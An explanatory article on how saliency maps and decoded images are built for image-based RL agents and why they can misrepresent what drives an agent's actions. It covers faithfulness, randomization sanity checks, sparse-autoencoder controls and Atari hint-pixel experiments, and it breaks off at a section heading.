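# When decoded images and saliency maps mislead about why an agent acts

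## How saliency maps and decoded images are made, and what makes them faithful

Some artificial agents, such as a program that plays a video game from the screen or a robot that steers by camera, choose their actions based on images. A neural network inside the agent turns each image into an action. Training adjusts the network's numbers until its actions earn a high reward. Because no programmer writes down the rule the network follows, anyone who wants to know why the agent turned left has to work it out from those numbers.

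People often use pictures to explain why an agent acts as it does. A *saliency map* is a heat map over the input image that scores how much each region affects the network's output. A *decoded image* is a picture that a second network, the decoder, produces from the agent's internal numbers. People tend to read it as what the agent perceives or expects. Either picture can look sensible and still mislead people about what drives the agent's actions.

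Saliency maps have been popular for years. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers, with a cut-off of 2024, on agents that learn by trial and reward. Of the 54 that explain an action by scoring parts of the input, 32 use saliency maps. This is probably an undercount, since Saulières did not try to list them all. Only 55 of the 238 papers that deal directly with explanation compare their explanations with another method's.

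### From a frame to an action

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that play old Atari console games such as Pong and Breakout. At each time step, the agent receives an *observation*, which is one greyscale frame of the game reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. Four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, detect local patterns. A 256-unit layer with memory then combines those patterns with information kept from earlier frames. Together these layers form the *encoder*, and its 256 output numbers are the *latent state*, the network's summary of the current situation.

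A final layer takes the latent state and outputs one number for each possible action, plus a *value estimate*, which is a prediction of future reward. Rescaling the action numbers to add up to one gives the probability that the agent picks each action. The agent's *policy* is the function from its observations to these probabilities.

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so the agent needs its memory of earlier frames to work out the direction. A heat map over the current frame leaves out what the agent remembers from those earlier frames.

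Some agents also have a *world model*, a network that predicts how the situation will develop if the agent takes a given action. The agent can use it to plan or to train on imagined games. Here too, the encoder usually has to infer the latent state from the whole history of observations and actions, because a single observation may not show everything that affects the future (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026).

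### Three ways to make a saliency map

A gradient map scores each pixel of an image x by how fast one of the network's outputs f(x), such as the number for "move left", changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. The score for pixel i is |∂f/∂xᵢ|. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as replacing the network, near one image, with a linear formula whose coefficients are the gradients. One backward pass through the network computes all the scores. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, works on the last convolutional layer. It weights each of that layer's feature maps Aₖ by its average gradient ωₖ and displays the positive part of Σ ωₖAₖ.

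A gradient measures how the network's output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. If the output for "move left" has levelled off at its maximum, the gradient can be close to zero even at the pixels that raised it. Greydanus and colleagues also point out that changing an image along the gradient tends to move it away from any image that could really occur, so the map may describe the network's response to frames the game never shows.

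Occlusion avoids tiny steps by covering part of the image and running the network again. In the notation of *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), the score of a patch comes down to

S = q(I) − q(I′),

where I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the patch covered, and q is the return the agent predicts for the action it originally chose. Sliding the patch over the frame fills in the map. The trouble is that a grey square is itself a new object with new edges, which is why Greydanus and colleagues blur the region instead. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two effects: when the output drops, the cause may be the missing information or the damage done by removing it.

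Attention maps come from a module inside the network. The module computes a relevance score eᵢ for each image region, turns the scores into weights αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ), which add up to one, and passes on the weighted sum Σ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the network's description of region i. The map is made of these weights, so it takes no extra computation, and it looks like a direct record of where the agent "looked". Attention maps are the largest family in Saulières's count, with 15 works, against 10 for occlusion and its relatives and 7 for gradients.

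But a large αᵢ shows only that the module passed vᵢ to later layers, which may discard it. After a few layers, vᵢ may also describe much more than region i. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, a network that repeatedly exchanges information between image patches by attention, to count black shapes on a grid. They ran it on an image with two shapes and on the same image with one shape removed. Then they took the middle-layer description of the remaining shape from the two-shape run and put it in the matching place in the one-shape run. The count rose from one to two. The shape looked identical in both images, so its description must have included information about the rest of the scene. A heat map highlighting that location would correctly show where the network stored the information, but the information may well have come from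 elsewhere in the image.

### Decoders trained with the agent and decoders trained afterwards

The simplest decoder D is trained to minimise ‖D(z) − o‖², the squared difference between the image it produces from the latent state z and the observation o that the agent received. An accurate image is evidence of different things depending on whether this error also trains the encoder.

In Dreamer, a family of agents with world models, training the decoder helps shape the latent state that the policy receives, even though the policy never receives a decoded image. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that the reconstruction error forces the information in the observations through the latent state, while the policy and the value estimate learn only from sequences of latent states that the world model predicts. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second Dreamer, tested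 this by preventing either the image error or the reward error from shaping the latent state, and found that the agent's success relied on the image error. The third version, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), gives reconstruction the same weight in training as the term for predicting the next latent state.

Reconstruction training rewards the encoder for keeping the scoreboard and the background scenery, whether or not the policy needs them, because keeping them lowers the decoder's error. Another term in the training partly offsets this by favouring latent states that are easy to predict, as *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) notes. Still, a crisp scoreboard in a Dreamer reconstruction is weak evidence about the policy. In the original version of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing agent, the model learns to predict only quantities that matter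 for planning, so it isn't trained to reconstruct images.

The alternative is to finish training the agent, freeze it, and then fit a decoder to its latent states. *H-JEPA* (2026) does this with a world model for visual planning and labels the decoder as for visualization only. *LePlanner* (2026) also keeps its decoder out of the control loop. Because the agent is frozen, training the decoder cannot add information to the latent state, but the decoder can add details to the image that the latent state does not contain. LePlanner's latent state has 192 numbers, while the decoded frame has about 150,000 values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours), so the decoder must fill in much of the image from what it learned about such scenes.

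*LePlanner* limits what it concludes from decoded images according to how accurate the decoder is. In an environment with two rooms, the decoder reproduced unseen frames almost exactly, so an odd-looking picture could count as evidence about the world model. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the decoder did 3.7 times better than drawing the average frame. That was accurate enough to locate the block and the pusher, but not to draw conclusions from a blurry image.

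### Present, decodable, used

Suppose a decoded frame from a Pong agent shows the ball, the paddles and a sharp "3" on the scoreboard. A viewer might conclude that the score is present in the input, that it can be decoded from the latent state, or that the policy uses it. The image is much stronger evidence for some of these claims than for others.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give definitions precise enough to work with. A quantity M is *decodable* if some decoder in a stated family recovers it from the latent state with an error below a stated tolerance. So the word always carries a rider: decodable by what, and how well? The network *uses* M if forcing M to a different value changes what the network does:

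P(output | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(output | do(M = m₂)) for some m₁ and m₂.

The "do" means that someone sets the value from outside. Observing that outputs differ when M differs would not be enough, because something else might change both.

The latent state can also encode information in a way that no decoder can fully reverse. If it keeps only the square of the ball's distance from the centre line, a decoder can recover the distance, but even the best one cannot tell whether the ball is left or right of the line.

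A decoded image can show information that the policy doesn't use. Suppose the latent state of a toy Pong agent is (b, s), where b is the ball's position relative to the paddle and s is the score. The policy computes 2b + 0s and moves the paddle right if the result is positive. A decoder that receives b and s can draw the ball and the scoreboard perfectly. If s changes from 3 to 20, the decoded scoreboard changes too, but the paddle's movement stays the same because the policy gives s zero weight.

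If we swap the weights, the policy computes 0b + 2s. This agent steers by the scoreboard and ignores the ball, so it will play terribly. For any given b and s, its decoded image is the same as the first agent's, because the decoder doesn't use the policy's weights. The decoded image therefore can't distinguish the two agents. An occlusion map would, because covering the scoreboard changes only the second agent's action.

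An agent can also use an input for one output but not another. If the original agent had a value estimate of b + s, the score would affect its forecast of reward but still not its move. Greydanus and colleagues therefore make separate maps for the policy and the value estimate. Someone who mistakes one map for the other can draw the wrong conclusion even if both are accurate.

Trained networks show the same gap. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a small network to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum. A linear probe, a very simple decoder for one fact, recovered the pendulum's energy from the network's activations with an R² of 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then overwrote the energy reading with the value from another swing and let the network finish its prediction. The change in the prediction had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy. When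 they attached a new output that predicts the pendulum's turning point, which is determined by the energy, the same overwriting gave a correlation of +0.97, even though the energy was equally decodable in both cases.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports something similar for a network that solves Sudokus and mazes. Probes could decode many facts about the puzzle from the network's latent states, but deleting the directions they found had a weak effect, or one comparable to deleting random directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent from neuroscience. Experimenters could decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

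A network can also use information that probes decode poorly. In Huang and Chang's counting network, probes decoded the count poorly from object patches in the middle layers, yet swapping those patches flipped the answer. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate but swapping the patches had no effect, so someone relying on the probes alone would have picked the wrong layer.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding (2023) that activations represent something only if the system uses that information for its task. The paper objects that tying representation to a task makes the notion much less general. Whether or not representation requires use, a decoder alone cannot show whether the policy uses what the decoder draws.

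### Two cues that can stand in for each other

Saliency maps at least measure something about the output, so they speak more directly to use. They have a blind spot of their own.

A hypothetical driving agent brakes at strength max(A, B), where A is 1 if the traffic light is red and B is 1 if the car ahead shows its brake lights. When both cues are present, the agent brakes at full strength. Covering only the traffic light leaves the strength at max(0, 1) = 1, and covering only the brake lights leaves it at max(1, 0) = 1. An occlusion map that covers one cue at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, even though the agent stops braking when both are covered.

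An overseer who trusted that map would conclude that neither cue mattered and look for a third reason. Gradients don't solve this problem. When A and B are exactly equal, max(A, B) has no gradient, so the software's output depends on a convention. If A is slightly larger, the gradient gives all the credit to A and none to B.

One response is to require *completeness*, which Wang and colleagues list among the axioms that researchers impose on attribution methods. Completeness means that the scores sum to the difference between the output for the actual image and the output for a blank baseline. Here the difference is 1 and the occlusion scores sum to 0, so the map fails. Shapley values, which come from game theory, satisfy completeness. They average each cue's effect on the output over every order in which the cues could be added, which gives each cue ½.

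That repairs the total and loses something else. Compare three possible braking rules, all with both cues on:

| Braking rule | Drop if A is covered | Drop if B is covered | Drop if both are covered | Shapley value of each cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(A, B): either cue is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| (A + B)/2: each cue adds half | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| min(A, B): both cues are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

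The Shapley values are identical for agents that behave quite differently when a truck hides the traffic light. Occlusion distinguishes the three rules, giving each cue a score of 0, ½ or 1 depending on the rule. But an agent that ignores both cues would also score 0 for each, just like max(A, B). Only covering both cues at once shows the difference, and an ordinary map leaves that test out. Because a heat map has one number per region, it can't show that either cue is enough on its own, which is a fact about the pair.

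Covering pairs of regions is possible in principle, but an 80-by-80-pixel frame divided into 5-by-5-pixel patches has 256 patches and 32,640 pairs. Pairs may also not be enough, because an agent may have more than two copies of a cue.

Redundancy causes the same trouble inside the network. If the latent state holds several copies of a quantity, overwriting one of them may change nothing. Liao and Cao say their method understates use for this reason, which is grounds for a bit more caution about their null results. The null result in the pendulum case is believable partly because the next state follows from the current angle and speed, so the network does not need the energy. Hu and colleagues describe a related effect in language models, where later components partly make up for the loss after researchers disable an earlier one. A large effect from an intervention is therefore decent evidence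 that the network uses a quantity, but the lack of an effect from changing one thing at a time is much weaker evidence that it does not.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language software, but its terms also fit saliency maps and decoded images well. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For an agent, a faithful explanation correctly describes what causes the action. An explanation can have either property without the other.

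Whether a picture is faithful depends on what someone claims it shows. In the toy Pong game, the decoded scoreboard accurately shows the latent state, but it is unfaithful if presented as an explanation of why the paddle moved.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing for faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Checking whether people perform better with the explanation doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the map highlighted meaningful words, and their decisions would improve, even though the map never reflected the model's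 reasoning.

This is in tension with Saulières's recommendation that every method for explaining agents should have at least a user study, which only 55 of the 238 papers had. A user study can show that people understand a tool and benefit from it. But the agents most in need of oversight are those that act for reasons nobody expected, and a faithful map of such an agent will look wrong. People may well prefer the map that highlights the ball to the map that correctly highlights the scoreboard.

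A test of faithfulness has to use the agent's behaviour instead. The usual test for heat maps is erasure. Removing the highest-scoring regions should change the decision, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should not. The braking agent's occlusion map fails this test because erasing both of its zero-scoring cues together changes the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to an assumption behind heat maps in general, that each part of the input contributes independently. They report the assumption without endorsing it, and max(A, B) is about the simplest function that violates it.

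They would also rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. They think it unproductive to ask only whether a method is faithful, because an explanation simplifies and enough searching will always turn up an input where it fails. The braking agent shows why the inputs matter. When the light is red and the road ahead is empty, covering the light releases the brake and covering the road does nothing. The occlusion map is exactly right in that case, but it goes wrong when a braking car pulls in ahead.

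## Saliency maps drawn from networks with random weights

An erasure test judges a heat map by how the network responds to altered images. Another way to catch an unfaithful map is to alter the network instead, by replacing all its trained weights with random numbers. This removes everything the network learned, so a map that looks the same before and after can't have been showing what the network learned.

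In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) drew several popular kinds of saliency map from networks with random weights and found that some hardly differed from the maps drawn from trained networks. They also showed that an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures much like some of these maps, even though it uses no trained network. The networks in their study label images rather than act, but people draw the same maps for agents, and researchers have since run the same test on agents that play Atari games.

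### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

The main test, a cascade, replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and redraws the map. It then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. A second version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves all the others as trained, which helps show which layers a map depends on.

In the third test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels at random and trained each network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of its training images. The network can only do this by memorising, because the labels no longer have anything to do with the images, and it does no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map can't be explaining how images relate to labels. The researchers give the example of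 CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where an explanation that stays the same after the reassignment wasn't about the diagnosis.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and scrambled its weights in 17 stages. It also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, and trained both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The small networks reached 99.2% and 98.7% accuracy on new digits, and they were the only ones used in the label test.

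They compared the maps using four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels by score, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third was SSIM, a standard index of how similar two images are in local brightness, contrast and structure. The fourth compared the directions of edges in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared real gradient maps for 50 images with random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a high score indicated a real resemblance.

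### Which maps changed

Several of the maps differ only in how they treat the gradient. A *ReLU* is a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

| Map | How it works | Effect of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Scores each pixel by how fast the output changes with it | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by their gradients | Changed |
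| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back | Hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps | Hardly changed |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness | Kept the object's shape, scrambled the signs |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient on a straight path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Kept the object's shape, scrambled the signs |

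With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps after several stages of randomizing the network, and the correlation of absolute values with the original maps stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still showed the bird, but they had completely changed in which pixels they marked as counting for the label and which against it.

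Whether Grad-CAM passes depends somewhat on the measure. On Inception v3, its maps and Guided Backprop's changed the least as measured by SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues still passed Grad-CAM, because they saw its maps change when they scrambled the network's weights and become more disconnected when they trained the network on shuffled labels.

The results with shuffled labels were otherwise similar. Gradient maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop maps changed a bit but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and someone who saw only the shuffled-label map could easily have accepted it. The starkest example was a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backprop map was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network with entirely random weights.

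Part of the Guided Backprop result came from a bug. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that an error in the original code kept the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the scrambling reached the early layers. When they reran the test, scrambling the last layer still left the Guided Backprop map identical. The finding therefore holds for later layers, but the stronger claim that no change to the network affects the map does not. The X-ray comparison used a fully random network, so the bug may have affected it too.

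### How an untrained filter draws an edge

A saliency map drawn from a network with random weights can still show something recognisable. Adebayo and colleagues explain why with a very small network that slides a single 3-by-3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position, and sums the results. The same effect occurs in one dimension, where it is easy to work through by hand.

Suppose a row of ten pixels has five bright pixels (1) followed by five dark ones (0), and the filter is (−1, 0, 1). At each position, the filter subtracts the left neighbour from the right neighbour. The result is 0 wherever the row is flat and −1 at pixels 5 and 6, on either side of the edge. The variable aⱼ is 1 if the ReLU at position j is on and 0 if it is off. The paper counts a ReLU at exactly zero as on, so every aⱼ is 1 except a₅ and a₆.

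Pixel j enters the output twice, with a plus sign as the right neighbour of position j − 1 and with a minus sign as the left neighbour of position j + 1. Its gradient is therefore aⱼ₋₁ − aⱼ₊₁.

| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right neighbour minus left | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | on | on | off | off | on | on |
| Gradient | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

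The two contributions cancel in the flat stretches but not next to a ReLU that is off, so the interior of the map is zero except for +1, +1, −1, −1 around the edge. The two pixels at each end of the row lack one of their two filter positions, so they get nonzero gradients unrelated to the image. If a ReLU with an input of exactly zero counted as off, this row would give a blank interior, and a row running from dark to bright would show the edge instead.

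This filter is untrained. Different weights would give different numbers, but within any flat region all the ReLUs are in the same state, so all the gradients are equal. Any structure in the map must come from places where the brightness changes. An overseer who sees a neat outline of an enemy ship in a game might be seeing only the effect of those brightness changes.

Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply to stacked layers, and they were right to be cautious. In their own tests on deep networks, randomizing the weights changed the plain gradient a lot, so the edge argument can't by itself explain why Guided Backprop maps barely change.

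### The image that multiplication puts back

Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply gradients by the image. A black pixel has brightness 0, so its gradient-times-input score is 0 whatever the network does. A white digit on a black background therefore produces a digit-shaped map even if the gradients are noise. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying images by random vectors, and the structure of the image dominated the result, especially when the background was black.

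The formula is clearest for a linear model f(x) = w · x. The gradient is w at every point on the path from the baseline x̄ to the image x, so

IG(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ w dα = (x − x̄) ⊙ w,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* prints half this value because a stray α got into the integral. Completeness shows that the half is wrong. The scores have to add up to f(x) − f(x̄), which is w · (x − x̄), and the printed version adds up to only half of that. The slip does no harm to the argument, since halving every score leaves the map looking the same.

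Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, objected in *A Note About* to how an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had measured similarity. The workshop paper had compared only absolute values. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline they all score exactly zero in both maps. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two unrelated random vectors of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are set to zero in the same places.

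When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation between the trained network's map and the scrambled network's map fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4, roughly the correlation one gets from multiplying the same image by two random vectors. When they restored the signs, it fell to 0. They also point out that the scores sum to almost zero once the network is random, but the usual display hides this by stretching every map to full brightness.

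*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* took up these objections by reporting correlations with and without signs. I don't think much disagreement is left here.

The signed scores depend on the weights, but the picture people look at mostly shows the input. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed the cause by leaving out the multiplication by the input. Without it, integrated-gradients maps for Inception looked random after a few layers were scrambled, and their SSIM with the original was almost half as high. For a text classifier, the maps changed with or without the multiplication, because adding up the scores within each word obscures the input's pattern. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend drawing the map both ways and comparing the results.

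### Why some maps ignore the last layers

Guided Backprop is one of a family of methods that send scores backwards through the network using modified rules instead of the ordinary gradient. Sixt and colleagues tested eight of them, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output's score among the units of each layer in turn. Seven produced maps that did not depend on the later layers, at least in their usual settings. This is a serious fault because the last layer produces the final decision.

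Several of these rules pass back only positive amounts, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which maps every starting vector to the same direction. For example, suppose there are two scores, and each layer keeps two thirds of each score in place and moves one third to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts at (1, 0) and becomes (0.67, 0.33), then (0.56, 0.44), then (0.52, 0.48). An explanation of "dog" starts at (0, 1) and ends at (0.48, 0.52), so the two are almost the same after three layers.

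Real networks behaved like this too. On one image, an LRP map for the label "Persian cat" was nearly identical to the map for "King Charles spaniel". If this happened with a game-playing agent, the map for "move left" would be nearly identical to the map for "move right". DeepLIFT was the only method that passed. It lets positive and negative scores mix as they move back through the network, and when Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, it failed too.

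Guided Backprop fails in a slightly different way, since it applies a ReLU to the gradient. Sixt and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Nie and colleagues, which indicates that the method tends to reconstruct the input. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more charitably, as representations of the input information that the network uses rather than scores of the pixels. Even if that is right, a viewer who assumes the brightest pixels are the most important is misreading the map.

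### Whether the test is fair

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, think the choice of images biased the comparison between trained and random networks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too. The two maps then match even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the network. In causal terms, the task affects both the trained network and the images, so it confounds the comparison.

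They designed tasks where finding the obvious object in an image was not enough to give the right answer. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from half digits. In another, they added shapes to the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In a third, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backprop gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. For the espresso and baboon, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map covered both photographs.

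Yona and Greenfeld's result shows that Guided Backprop isn't independent of the network in general. But they compared trained networks with fully random ones, early layers included, so their result doesn't rule out the remaining criticism, which concerns the later layers. The map can reflect how training changed the early layers and still miss what the last layers do with their output. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that a carefully run test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad, since both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop now pass.

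The network matters as well as the task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested programs that find and label objects in a scene, and the results depended more on the detector than on the method. Guided Backprop did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector has no ReLUs for the method to modify, so the method behaved like the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard artefact appeared in the scrambled maps and raised their SSIM. The study used only 15 images for the weight test, and much of the scoring was by eye.

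Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise what may be the most damaging objection. Several of them helped invent LRP, which does badly on the test, so they have a stake in the outcome, but their argument doesn't depend on who makes it. They ran an erasure test on 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the highest-scoring patches with blurred ones and recording how far the prediction fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking from the scrambled-weights test.

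They trace part of the gap to noise. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, so two maps of unrelated static score close to zero, which is an excellent score on this test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like static, so their good scores may partly reflect noise.

The rest of the gap comes from scrambling the network from the top down. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay dominant. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group more influence than the stronger one at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. In one such network, scrambling a layer left the outputs strongly correlated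 with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

Still, Guided Backprop's success at erasure doesn't remove all doubt about the method. An object's outline may be a good guess at what matters to almost any image classifier, and a method could highlight that outline without using the network's last layers. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the network should change the map, but they want people to use the randomization test as a yes-or-no check rather than to rank methods.

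Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the randomization test with two new versions. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and scrambles the network's layers from the bottom up. Gradient maps did worse than before, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only a small part of the difference. The second version scrambles the whole network and measures whether the map's scores become more disordered, instead of measuring how similar the maps are. It rests on the assumption that a scrambled network should give a less informative map.

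### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

Researchers now use similar controls on a newer tool, the *sparse autoencoder*. It rewrites each activation vector inside a network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. People call these directions features and hope that each stands for one concept. As with heat maps, it's easy to find examples that look convincing.

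Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In many settings, the resulting features reconstructed the activations about as accurately as features from trained models did. They also scored about as well on automated interpretability, where another language model tries to describe what each feature responds to. A feature can apparently be easy to describe because it follows a pattern in the text, even when the model has learned nothing about it.

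Other measures distinguish trained networks from random ones more clearly. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, those fitted to a trained model clearly beat those fitted to a random one in most tests that use labelled concepts, but only slightly in automated interpretability. Some of that advantage comes from the underlying models, since simple probes were 94% accurate on the trained model's activations and 84% accurate on the random model's. Much can therefore be decoded from a network that has learned nothing, which makes an untrained encoder a useful baseline for decoded images.

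Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. They froze its directions at random values, froze the weights that decide when each feature is active, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These partly random autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing for concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour through the autoencoder's features.

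The last of the three versions is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but a direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with one that training picks out. Even so, the scores are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial activations, built from 3,200 known features, supports this. Three of the four autoencoder designs reconstructed the activations well, explaining about 71% of the variance, but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

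### What failing and passing prove

If a saliency map stays the same when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones, it cannot describe what the network learned, however sensible it looks. It might still reveal something about the network's architecture or the image. This conclusion applies only to the randomized layers and the form of map compared, since signed and unsigned versions of integrated gradients can give different results. It also depends on the randomization having changed the network's output, which is worth checking first in a network with skip connections.

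Passing the randomization test proves much less than failing it, because a map can pass if it depends on the weights in some way or is merely noisy. For example, the toy Pong agent computes 2b + 0s, where b is the ball's position and s is the score. If a coding error makes a saliency tool display the two weights in the wrong order, the map will wrongly show that the agent steers by the score and ignores the ball. The map still changes completely when the weights are scrambled, so it passes. To find the error, someone has to change the score on the screen and see that the paddle doesn't move.

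## Atari agents that were given the answer in extra pixels

A saliency map is easiest to check when someone already knows what the agent relies on. Greydanus and colleagues created such cases by adding a few pixels to the frames of three Atari games to encode the move a strong player would make. An agent trained on these frames can score well by copying that move, so a faithful map should highlight the added pixels, and theirs did. This is some of the better evidence for saliency maps on agents, but later tests of the same method had much worse results, and a flaw that researchers planted is easier to find than one nobody suspects.

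### Blurring one spot at a time

The method takes the current frame I and blurs it around one pixel:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

A is a blurred copy of the whole frame. The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fades to 0 along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered frame I′ is blurred at that spot and sharp everywhere else. If the spot is on the ball in Pong, the ball smears into a faint patch, and the agent has less information about the ball's position.

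The network then runs again on I′, with its memory of earlier frames left alone. The spot's score for the policy is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where π is the list of numbers the network computes for the actions, one each, before it turns them into probabilities. If the blur changes one action's number by 2 and leaves the others as they were, the spot scores ½ × 2² = 2. For the value estimate V, the score is ½ (V(I) − V(I′))². Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel, enlarged the result to the size of the frame, and overlaid the policy's map in blue and the value estimate's map in red.

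Blurring a flat area changes nothing, so empty background scores zero even if the agent relies on its being empty.

### Hint pixels

To plant the flaw, Greydanus and colleagues started with a strong "expert" agent for each of Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They added a row of hint pixels at the top of every frame, whose brightness encoded the expert's most probable action, and trained new agents to predict the expert's moves from these frames. They trained control agents the same way but with random values in the hint pixels, so these agents had to learn from the game itself.

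Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but they could in all three games by using the saliency maps.

The control agents make this result much stronger. Some saliency methods highlight any sharp edge, as the tests on random networks showed. Such a method would have marked the hint pixels for both kinds of agent. The blur maps differed between the two kinds, even though their frames had the same layout, so the maps must have reflected something the agents had learned.

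Still, the comparison was by eye, with no numerical score. Hint pixels are also a nearly ideal target for blurring, because they are small and always in the same place. Showing the agents wrong hints would have been a more direct test, since an agent that copies the hints should then make bad moves.

### What 31 students made of the maps

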